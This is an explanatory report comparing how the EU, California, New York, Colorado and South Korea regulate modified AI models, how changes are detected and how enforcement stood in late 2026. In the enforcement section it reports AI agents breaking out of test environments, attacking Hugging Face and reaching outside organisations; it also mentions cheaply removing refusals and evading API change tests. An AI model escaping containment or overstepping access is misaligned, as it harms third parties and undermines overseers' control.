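Colorado's 2024 AI Act never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, and the state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement in the meantime, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). On 14 May 2026, weeks before the Act was due to start, the governor signed a narrower replacement, which Morrison Foerster (2026) describes as a lighter-touch regime. The replacement applies from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

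The federal government could still override the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them and singled out Colorado's law. In June 2026, a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The dispute was still unresolved at the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes EPIC's opposition to every such attempt.

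### California's running total

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to the text in *California SB 53* (2025), from the AI law database AGORA, this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also reads the total as cumulative. If the original developer did the extra training in the example, the model's total would reach 1.05×10^26 FLOP and the developer would become a "frontier developer".

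The position of an outside company is much less clear. A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the 10^26 specification. The company in the example has used only a tenth of that amount itself, so it can argue that it is not a frontier developer, even though its model is a frontier model. Nobody would then have duties for the model, because the original developer also used too little computing power to meet the specification. The counterargument is that the specification includes the original run and does not require the same person to have carried out both runs. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) thinks the text seems to favour counting the computing power from both runs.

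Both readings have awkward results. If the base model's compute counts, a law firm that fine-tunes an open model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP on its own documents becomes a frontier developer after a fine-tuning run of 1.3×10^20 FLOP. Curl's example is Airbnb, which makes extensive use of the open Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba and might come under the law by fine-tuning one for customer service. If the base model's compute doesn't count, companies that build products on open models, such as the coding-tool maker Cursor, could release models close to the frontier with little oversight. Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen's training compute, so a company or a regulator may be unable to calculate the total. The EU has fallback thresholds for cases where the compute is unknown, but SB 53 does not.

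Curl suggests counting all the compute used to train a modified model, including the base model's, but limiting the law to companies with a substantial AI development business. He hopes California's Department of Technology will make this change, but it can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. Both are difficult with a cumulative count when the base model's compute is secret. If the legislature adopts the baseline standards for all AI companies that state officials recommended in November, it will matter less whose compute counts.

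### When a modified model needs a new report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report includes basic information such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, is above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators took part.

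SB 53 does not define "substantial modification." Each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so two companies could make the same change and only one might have to report it. Smaller frontier developers do not need a framework, which leaves them without a written criterion. Because the term is not limited to further training, a company's criteria could include new tools or longer reasoning.

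Out of Control's *More on SB 53* objects that an original developer may have to report on changes made by strangers it cannot identify, especially if anyone can download the model. That reading seems unlikely, because the duty begins when a frontier developer releases the modified version, and the original developer has not released a copy that an anonymous programmer altered and published. The more likely problem is that nobody reports on that copy.

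### The derivative rule in SB 1047

SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had a clearer rule for outsiders who modified a model. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, as thezvi explains in *Guide to SB 1047*, it would have been a "derivative" of the original, and the original developer would have remained responsible for it.

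The compute limit was a fixed amount, so it was a smaller share of the original compute for larger base models. It was 30% for a base model of 10^26 FLOP, almost the same as the EU's one third, and 3% for a model of 10^27 FLOP.

The company's run in the example would take about 5.6 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours at the speed the European Commission assumes in its examples. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about $11 million, slightly more than the bill's cost threshold. But the run uses only a third of the compute needed to meet the bill's compute threshold, and the base model was too small for the bill to cover.

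SB 1047 would have made it clear to small modifiers that they were exempt, but it would have held open-model developers responsible for the actions of people they could not control. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the bill would have required developers to take steps against misuse of their models by others, whereas SB 53 mainly requires policies and reports and does not make developers liable for what happens downstream.

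### New York drops its rule on distillation

The first version of the RAISE Act covered models above 10^26 FLOP whose compute had cost more than $100 million. According to a client alert on JD Supra, it also covered smaller models distilled from such a model, if their compute had cost more than $5 million. The final version uses California's definition instead, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. The official text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same running total as SB 53 and no rule on distillation.

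Suppose a developer trains a model with 2×10^26 FLOP and uses it to teach a smaller one, which takes 2×10^25 FLOP. At the same chip price, the smaller model costs about $22 million. It would have been a frontier model under the first version but is not one under the final version. The developer still has duties for the larger model, but it doesn't have to publish a transparency report on the smaller one, even if it sells only that one. Another company that distilled the larger model would have no duties under the Act. Curl thinks California may need to count the larger model's compute to close this gap, though he accepts that the figure would be hard to trace.

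Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies are not frontier developers if they only use, host or build applications on other companies' models. The Act therefore does not cover a company that only connects another company's model to tools or wraps it in an agent. The firm does not list fine-tuning among these exempt activities, so a company that further trains another company's model faces the same uncertainty as in California.

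New York gives developers 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, to report a critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. Unlike California, it also requires large frontier developers to file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services and renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes. Selling a model can therefore create a new filing duty even if nobody has modified it.

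When Governor Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act, her memo allowed a developer to describe the limits of its knowledge when reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated company had modified, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final provisions on incident reports do not repeat this, but a large developer can still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

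### Colorado: from new risks to new uses

The bill introduced in the Colorado General Assembly (2024) already tied developers' duties to an "intentional and substantial modification". In the signed Act, this meant a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. The Act exempted a change to a system that continues to learn after release if the deployer had determined the change in advance in its first impact assessment and the technical documentation described it. Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act sets similar conditions.

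The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps the term "intentional and substantial modification" from the law it replaces, but redefines it as a deliberate change that materially alters a system's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. The bill drops the exception for learning, but a system that only learns within the same use would not meet the new definition anyway.

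Retraining the retailer's screening tool widened the gap between men and women on the shortlist. Under the 2024 Act, this would probably have been a substantial modification unless it had been anticipated in the impact assessment. Under the 2026 law it is not, because the tool still screens job applicants. If the vendor did the retraining, it would probably count as a "material update", a lesser category for changes likely to affect relevant outputs or performance. The vendor would have to tell its customers within a reasonable time and keep records for three years. The 2026 law doesn't require an impact assessment, so nobody would have to repeat one, but discrimination law still applies.

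Colorado's 2026 law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care. A company that modifies a tool so that the law newly covers it becomes the tool's developer. If an unaffiliated company changes the use of a tool that the law already covers, the earlier developer loses that status. A company that builds a tool only for internal use is not a developer. An employer that sets up a general assistant to rank applicants would therefore remain a deployer in Colorado, although it could become the provider of a high-risk system in the EU. As a deployer, it would have to tell applicants about the tool, explain a rejection within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review.

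The two laws also differ on CV summaries, whose status in the EU is uncertain. Colorado excludes the use of a tool to summarise information for human review, as long as the tool doesn't produce a score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision.

### South Korea's mixed test

According to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, South Korea's safety duties for the most advanced models apply only if a model's cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP, it uses state-of-the-art technology, and it could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights.

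The duties normally fall on the developer that trained the model, but a company that substantially modifies it can become responsible. The government's non-binding guidelines give several examples:

- retraining at least a third of the parameters;
- fine-tuning that changes the model's scope or risks;
- changing its architecture;
- integrating it with a high-impact system;
- changing where or how it operates so that its use expands.

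The Korean one-third threshold refers to parameters instead of compute, as the European one does. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every parameter slightly, so even the law firm's run of 1.3×10^20 FLOP could exceed the threshold. An adapter might add less than 1% to the number of parameters, so it would stay below the threshold even after a much longer run. The guidelines' other examples reduce this problem because they include changes to a model's risks, which would cover an adapter that made the model more dangerous.

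South Korea also has a category of "high-impact" AI, which covers systems used in areas such as energy, health care, transport, employment and loans if they can significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. According to Eichen, a system generally falls outside the category if a person with proper authority genuinely reviews its output and makes the final decision.

A staffing decision can change a system's status in South Korea. If recruiters read every application that a tool ranks low, the tool may not be high-impact. If the employer then has them read only one in twenty, the tool may become high-impact without any change to the software. In the EU, the tool would be high-risk in both cases.

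In South Korea, a business that uses another company's AI to provide a service becomes a developer itself if it makes a significant, fundamental change. Under the guidelines, this depends on how far the system still resembles the original, whether its purpose has changed, and whether the original developer could have foreseen the change. Building a general-purpose model into a high-impact system counts as such a change. The business then has a developer's duties in addition to its own. Baker Botts notes that a business that leaves the system's functions substantially unchanged can rely on some of the measures the developer has already taken. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), so the ministry's power to order corrections may matter more to large companies.

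### One training run under six sets of rules

Suppose the company in the opening example has annual revenue of $200 million and sells its modified model as a general assistant. It advertises no high-risk uses and prohibits them in its usage policy.

| Law | Duties for the company | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Normally none as a model provider | The run adds 11% to the original compute, less than a third |
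| California, SB 53 | Unsettled; a basic transparency report if the base model's compute counts | The total is 1.05×10^26 FLOP |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Unsettled, for the same reason | The total is 1.05×10^26 FLOP |
| Colorado, 2026 law (from 2027) | None | The company does not offer the assistant for covered decisions |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Probably only transparency duties, such as labelling AI output | The total passes 10^26 FLOP, but the model may not be state of the art |
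| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Probably none | The base model and the run were both too small |

The result under Korean law is uncertain because "state of the art" is a matter of judgement. The model's total compute is only about a tenth of what leading models use, so the company can reasonably argue that the model isn't state of the art.

The answers differ partly because the laws address different dangers. The California and New York laws address catastrophes, which they define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Total compute is a rough guide to whether a model could contribute to one, regardless of who did the training. Colorado's law addresses decisions about individuals, for which training compute is nearly irrelevant. If the company built its model into a recruitment product and sold it to employers, it would become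 a developer in Colorado, the provider of a high-risk system in the EU and probably a developer of high-impact AI in South Korea, but its position under SB 53 would stay the same.

The laws also divide responsibility differently between original developers and modifiers, a choice Williams and colleagues describe as regulating upstream or downstream. SB 1047 left responsibility for most modified models with the original developer. Colorado can release the original developer when another company changes the use, and South Korea can give the modifier a developer's duties on top of its own. The EU can set a high threshold for modifiers in this example because the base model, at 9.5×10^25 FLOP, is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer already has to assess and reduce that risk. In California, the base model is below the threshold, so unless the outside company counts as a frontier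 developer, no one has to publish anything about the modified model, even though it exceeds the threshold.

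## How a change of status is detected

The public may never learn that a model has been modified if nobody has to publish anything about the modified version, as may happen in California. European law offers more ways to discover such changes, but most begin with a report from the company that made the change, and that company may not realise that its product's status has changed.

### From the first day to the first complaint

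If in March 2028 the retailer in Schnurr's example starts using its job-screening tool to choose employees for promotion, it very likely becomes the provider of a substantially modified system. The change leaves evidence in several places.

| When | Trace | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| First day | New instructions to the personnel department; performance reviews loaded into the tool | The retailer, and the vendor if the tool runs on its servers |
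| Before first use | Notice to employees and their representatives about a high-risk system | Employees |
| Before first use, if the retailer knows it is now the provider | New entry in the EU database | Everyone |
| While the tool runs | Log entries | Whoever holds the logs |
| The vendor's next monitoring review | Unfamiliar data or unusual results | The vendor, if it receives the retailer's data |
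| After a refused promotion | Complaint or incident report | The authority |

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events that help identify situations that may result in a substantial modification. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. They don't have to send them to an authority, so an inspector who arrives a year later may find that the relevant entries have been deleted. A log that records only the time and user of each query wouldn't show that a tool was ranking employees instead of applicants.

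After release, the provider must collect data on how its system performs in use, and deployers must pass on relevant information. This works reasonably well when a deployer notices a fault, but badly when the deployer has changed the system itself. Under Article 25(2), the original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, so its duty to monitor the deployer's copy may end before it learns of the change.

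Schnurr finds that the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. The original provider might still learn of the change, because a new provider can ask it for documentation and technical access. But a retailer that does not realise it has become a provider has no reason to ask. The original provider can reduce this problem by contractually requiring customers to notify it before they use the tool for anything new.

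**Registration.** The database entry for the vendor's tool gives its intended purpose as ranking outside candidates for entry-level retail jobs. An employee who learns that the retailer uses the tool for promotions could look up the entry and notice the mismatch. This does not require the retailer to admit anything, although it does have to tell its staff about the tool. A missing entry proves little, because the system may fall outside the high-risk category.

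**Impact assessments.** Some deployers must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. They include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the duty applies from 2 December 2027 and that the Commission is consulting on a template until 15 January 2027. Deployers must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment if relevant elements change. A public hospital that extended its recruitment tool to promotions would have to revisit its assessment, while the retailer would not need to do an assessment at all.

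**Incident reports.** Providers must report serious incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them, and sooner in the most serious cases. Serious incidents include deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Discriminatory promotions could qualify, but an employee who is passed over sees only one result. Someone has to compare many results before there is anything to report, and by then the tool may have influenced several rounds of promotions.

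### What the maker of a general assistant can see

These channels are mostly absent if the employer uses an ordinary office assistant to rank applicants. The assistant's maker has no high-risk logging or monitoring duties for it and has not registered it as a high-risk system. If the employer does not realise that this use makes it a provider, it will not register the assistant either.

The maker may still receive the employer's requests through an API, the interface that other companies' software uses to access a model. Schnurr doubts that this helps much in detecting a change of status. A provider with many API customers may find it difficult or impossible to monitor all their uses, and even one with few customers may see little of how they integrate the system. He also considers it an open question whether providers have to look for modifications.

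Even a provider that reads every request could misjudge how its system is being used. A CV and a job description sent with the question "How well does this person fit?" might come from a recruiter, which would suggest a high-risk use, or from an applicant preparing for an interview, which would not. Reading requests also exposes customers' confidential documents and job seekers' personal data. A developer that publishes its model for download can't monitor use this way because it receives no requests.

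The Commission detects changes of status among the most capable models mainly through providers' notifications that a model has passed 10^25 FLOP, which depend on the providers' own counts. Because the Commission allows a 30% margin of error, a provider could honestly estimate 9×10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, for a model that actually took 1.2×10^25. Updates to model reports under the Code of Practice also depend on the provider's judgement.

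Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, the companies that build products on others' models. These companies may be the first to notice that a model has changed, because their own products start behaving differently.

### Comparing a modified model with its original

An authority that has both versions of a model can test how much they differ. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes either measuring the difference in behaviour directly or estimating it from facts about the modification. The study includes no experiments, and its proposals do not represent the Commission's position.

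**Capability profiles.** An assessor estimates each model's level in four cognitive areas, using Burden and colleagues' method for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. The assessor then adds up the absolute differences between the two profiles to get the L1 distance. The following example uses invented scores.

| Version | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 | Area 4 | L1 distance from original | Largest single difference |
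|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| First modification | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second modification | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

The second modification adds 1.5 to the first one's 0.6. If the threshold were 2, neither modification would reach it alone, but the two together would. A threshold based on the largest single difference would not detect the combined change, because the largest difference stays at 0.6. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the L1 distance partly for this reason. The modifications add up only if they do not change the same ability in opposite directions.

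**Item-by-item answers.** Two models can reach the same score while making different mistakes. To find such differences, the assessor gives both models the same multiple-choice questions and measures how often they agree, after allowing for the agreement one would expect from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. The measure is called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

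Suppose both versions answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Unrelated models of that accuracy would agree on about 65% of the questions, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.653. If the two versions choose the same option 90% of the time, the score is (0.90 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The capability profile might show no change, although the versions disagree on one question in ten. The full version of the measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it is more informative but requires more access to the models.

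Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles because general-purpose models are defined by their broad abilities, and because agreement on individual answers depends heavily on the choice of questions. Item-by-item comparison suits an authority worried about one field, such as medical advice. Neither method is designed to show that a model has become more willing to help with dangerous requests. Such a change affects the model's propensities, and the researchers leave profiling those to future work.

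Testing both models thoroughly is laborious, so an assessor might instead use a proxy, such as the modification's cost, its compute, the amount and variety of its data, or its strength, measured for example by the number of parameters changed. No proxy works equally well for every modification technique. Quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with less numerical precision, can change the model's behaviour while using almost no compute and no training data. Removing a skill is also much easier than adding one, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects.

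The study proposes a sequence of experiments to find out which proxies work. Researchers would choose one technique, vary its settings systematically on several models, and compare each result with the original model's capability profile. For quantisation, they might reduce the precision to 8, 6 and 4 bits. If the settings reliably predicted the change in the profile, a regulator could turn a threshold for behaviour into a simpler one for the settings. The study does not test the Commission's one-third compute indicator in this way.

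The behavioural threshold is hard to set even with good measurements. It cannot be zero, because a model's answers vary randomly from one run to the next. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the number to policymakers, who would need to know how many modified models each possible threshold would cover. The researchers also doubt that anyone will soon be able to predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. This is a reason to test each modified version after training, even when the provider has declared the modification in advance.

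### Testing an API from outside

A customer or regulator that uses a model only through an API usually cannot examine its parameters, but can check whether its answers have changed. This requires comparing them with earlier answers or with answers from a trusted copy of the model.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test of whether an API and a reference model are the same model. The tester sends the same prompts to both, several times each, and counts how often pairs of answers match at each position in the text. If both are the same model, an API answer should resemble a reference answer about as much as two reference answers resemble each other. The tester then estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed.

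In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten samples per prompt, the test caught a median of 77.4% of quantised or watermarked versions at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much worse at detecting a modest reduction in precision. It could also detect fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of programming code, even though the test prompts asked the model to continue Wikipedia articles.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses at which companies offer a model) for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, their tests found that 11 endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published versions. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that alter a model's answers. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The researchers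 disclose this in the paper and say they did not share the work with the company before publication.

Even a low false-alarm rate causes problems in continuous monitoring. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate, run once a day, would raise three or four false alarms a year for a model that never changed. An auditor would therefore want to repeat a positive result before accusing anyone of changing the model.

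Later methods use less text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and request one token in reply, together with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. They repeat this several times, average the logarithms of the probabilities and compare the averages from two dates. They tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small models, made by fine-tuning, removing parameters or adding noise.

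| Method | Score for separating changed from unchanged models (0.5 = guessing, 1 = perfect) | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| The 2024 test by Gao and colleagues | 0.670 | $146 |
| Probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The cheap method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, though all three methods performed poorly on small adapters. It works only if the API returns probabilities. On OpenRouter, a popular gateway to many models, 23% of the reachable endpoints did. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found nine likely changes at one company, Fireworks, a rate of about two per endpoint a year. The method cannot determine whether the cause was a new model, a new system prompt or different chips.

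Other tests require less from the API. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the API's answers are distributed like the copy's. The tester needs that copy, so the method suits open models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method intended to detect changes from the first output token alone, without access to the model's internals.

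A company could evade any of these tests by recognising them. If it sends short, odd requests to the original model and customers' longer ones to a cheaper version, a tester who repeatedly sends "x" will see no change. Testers can make this harder by using prompts that resemble real work, such as a batch of invented CVs, but these prompts cost more to run.

### Changed behaviour and changed status

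Even a perfect test for changes to a model would not settle its legal status. The most sensitive method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which is far too little to make anyone a model provider under the compute indicator. Conversely, a new purpose can change the legal status without changing the model.

| Change | Would a test of the model's answers notice? | Effect on legal status in the EU |
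|---|---|---|
| An employer begins ranking applicants with an unchanged assistant | No | The employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system |
| An API company stores a model with much lower precision | Usually | Normally none for the model |
| A company cheaply removes a model's refusals | Probably | Usually none under the compute indicator |
| An outsider retrains a general-purpose model with 40% of the original compute | Almost certainly | The outsider normally becomes a model provider |
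| An office agent gains access to an applicant database | No, if the tester queries only the model | Unsettled; depends on the agent's purpose |

For a high-risk product, a changed answer is still a useful warning. If the model behind the retailer's screening tool starts giving different answers, the vendor should rerun its tests of ranking accuracy and fairness, because whether the change matters legally depends on the results for applicants. A serious drop in accuracy or fairness might mean that the tool has undergone a substantial modification, even though the vendor changed nothing itself.

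Detecting a change of purpose requires evidence such as prompt templates, staff instructions, invoices for new connections and interviews with users. Authorities can also compare a provider's advertising with its database entry. The company under investigation holds much of this evidence, so complaints from employees, customers and applicants are particularly important.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

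The AI Office's first cases concern leading models because the high-risk rules do not apply yet. In August, it sent its first formal requests for information, asking about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The requests went to dozens of companies (Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026)). According to Mätzler, the Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties.

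In October, the Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken out of test environments over the summer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Anthropic's gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had disclosed the incidents, but the Office judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. According to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their risk assessments, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

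*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January, and quotes a Commission spokesperson saying that the Commission is still assessing the replies. The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act reaches that far. If it does not, the Office will find it harder to demand information about what a changed model did before its release.

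The Commission could eventually go beyond fines. On 11 September its spokesperson said it could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No public case so far appears to concern a product that changed status after release.

The Commission has also drafted rules for investigations of AI systems under the AI Office's direct supervision, which include assistants built by the developer of the underlying model and AI in the largest online platforms. The Office would have five years to impose a fine, and six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Long periods matter because a change of purpose can go unnoticed for years. Consultation on the draft closed on 9 November, and the Commission plans to adopt it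 before the end of the year.

The draft also covers access to the evidence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, supports most of it in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) but asks for stronger protection for third parties that give the Commission information. A customer may not report its only supplier, and an employee may not report an employer, if the company can work out who reported it.

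The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, wrote an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about compute and test results. The AI Office can already demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine companies that give it false information. But its evaluation unit is small, so it can check few of those claims in depth.

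Claims about training compute are probably the easiest to verify, because a large training run leaves records of chips, cloud spending and electricity use. But an employer that starts ranking job applicants with its office AI assistant may leave only a few saved prompts as evidence.

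## Who must assess the system again, and what must be redone

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, whoever made the change that altered a system's regulatory status must usually bring it into compliance, even if another company built the system and knows far more about it.

### Who becomes the provider

A company becomes a system's provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. Under Article 25(1)(a), a company also becomes the provider if it merely puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market.

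If a staffing agency sells another firm's CV-ranking tool under the agency's own brand, the agency becomes the provider even though the software is the same. It needs a declaration of conformity in its own name and the supporting documents, though it can probably rely on the original tests. The two companies can divide the duties differently by contract, so the original maker may keep doing most of the work.

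Hacker and Holweg explain the rebranding rule by the trust that a brand creates, and would extend it by analogy to general-purpose models. They think a firm called Prompt Company would become a model provider by offering its staff an assistant named "PromptCompany-GPT", but could avoid this by choosing an invented name such as "UnicornGPT". The extension goes beyond the text, which covers only high-risk systems. It would also require a company to document the training of a model it had only renamed.

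If the original provider changes its own system, it remains the provider and does any new assessment itself.

### What the first provider still owes

Under Article 25(2), the original provider is no longer responsible for the changed system, but remains responsible for its other customers' unchanged copies. It must also help the new provider with documents and testing. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made failure to provide this help punishable by fines.

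The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not change its system "into a high-risk AI system". A provider whose system is already high-risk can hardly give that instruction, so it probably cannot rely on this exemption when a customer modifies the system. The exemption mainly helps makers of general assistants.

Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a system, model, tool or service for it must sign a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

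Articles 25(2) and 25(4) can apply to the same facts. Suppose an employer builds a CV-ranking tool on a general assistant whose maker has prohibited high-risk uses. Article 25(2) frees the maker from any duty to the employer, but Article 25(4) apparently requires the maker to sign an agreement to help, because it supplied a system that the employer integrated into a high-risk one.

The history of the amendments suggests that lawmakers did not intend the specific exemption to cover suppliers, although one could argue that it should prevail because it would otherwise have little effect. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that parliamentary officials wanted to extend the cooperation duties to general-purpose model providers and to penalise breaches. The final law does both. Lawmakers also rewrote the two paragraphs together and kept the exemption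 in only one.

Schnurr's companion paper for CERRE, written before the final text, proposes a compromise. Suppliers could rule out high-risk use in their terms, but the exclusion would not protect a supplier that had marketed its product for such uses or knowingly accepted them. Article 25(4) would apply only to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. This would exempt a web search service that an agent happens to call, whose provider may not know the agent exists. But most suppliers could avoid the duty by adding a sentence to their terms, and employers building high-risk tools might find no supplier willing to help.

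Information may also have to pass through several companies. The employer may have a contract with the assistant's maker but none with the developer of the underlying model. CERRE suggests that each company should get the necessary information from its own supplier and pass it on. Suppliers could publish general information, share test results under confidentiality agreements, and show the most sensitive material to a trusted third party. Sending that material to a regulator instead of the new provider might also protect trade secrets, but Article 25(4) currently provides no legal basis for doing so.

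### The new assessment, in order

After a substantial modification or a change to a high-risk purpose, the provider has to take these steps before it releases or uses the new version.

1. It updates the risk file with the hazards that the change brings and the measures against them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
2. It checks the training and test data for errors, gaps and bias, with regard to the people the system will affect.
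3. It tests accuracy, robustness and security against limits that it set beforehand.
4. It makes sure that the people overseeing the system can still understand, overrule and stop it.
5. It updates the technical documentation and the instructions for use.
6. It completes the conformity assessment, with a notified body if necessary, and signs a declaration of conformity.
7. It affixes the CE marking, which can be digital for software.
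8. It registers the system in the EU database if the use appears in Annex III. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead.

A company that has never been a provider also needs a quality management system, and building one may take longer than testing the change.

The data checks can require sensitive information that data protection law normally restricts. For example, a provider may need to know people's ethnicity to find out whether a tool treats ethnic groups differently. Article 4a, added in 2026, lets the provider use such information where other data would not be enough. The provider must restrict access to it, not pass it to anyone else, and delete it after correcting the bias. A customer that discovers a bias therefore cannot simply send the vendor the records that revealed it.

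Schnurr notes that under the Blue Guide, a modifier need not repeat tests or write new documents for aspects of the product that the change does not affect. The modifier must show which aspects are unaffected and sign the declaration for the whole product, even where it relies on old tests. If a vendor adds an interview calendar to its ranking tool, the old ranking tests normally remain valid. Fine-tuning allows far less reuse of old tests and documents because it can alter the model's answers to almost any input.

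Among Annex III uses, only biometric systems can need assessment by a notified body, and their providers can avoid it only by applying harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. Most of the standards are unfinished, so a customer-service tool that starts inferring callers' emotions from their voices would probably need a notified body, even though the original tool needed no conformity assessment.

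Until 2026, it was unclear which procedure applied to a system that was both a regulated product and an Annex III use. The European Parliament and Council then decided that the product procedure applies, so a provider cannot choose self-assessment merely because Annex III also lists its system.

### A hospital changes its triage system

Suppose that in 2029 a hospital licenses software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, using nurses' notes and vital signs. Emergency triage is a listed use in Annex III, and the software is also a medical device that a notified body had to assess. The hospital fine-tunes it on 60,000 past visits and connects it to the scheduling system, so that it books scans and treatment without a nurse's approval. The vendor's assessment did not cover either of these changes.

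The hospital has very probably made a substantial modification and become the provider. Suppose the software misranks 2% of the 150 patients who arrive each day. Previously, a nurse could correct those three rankings before they took effect. Now three patients a day may get the wrong appointment, and each wrong booking can also delay another patient.

| Step | What the hospital does | What the vendor must supply | If the vendor refuses |
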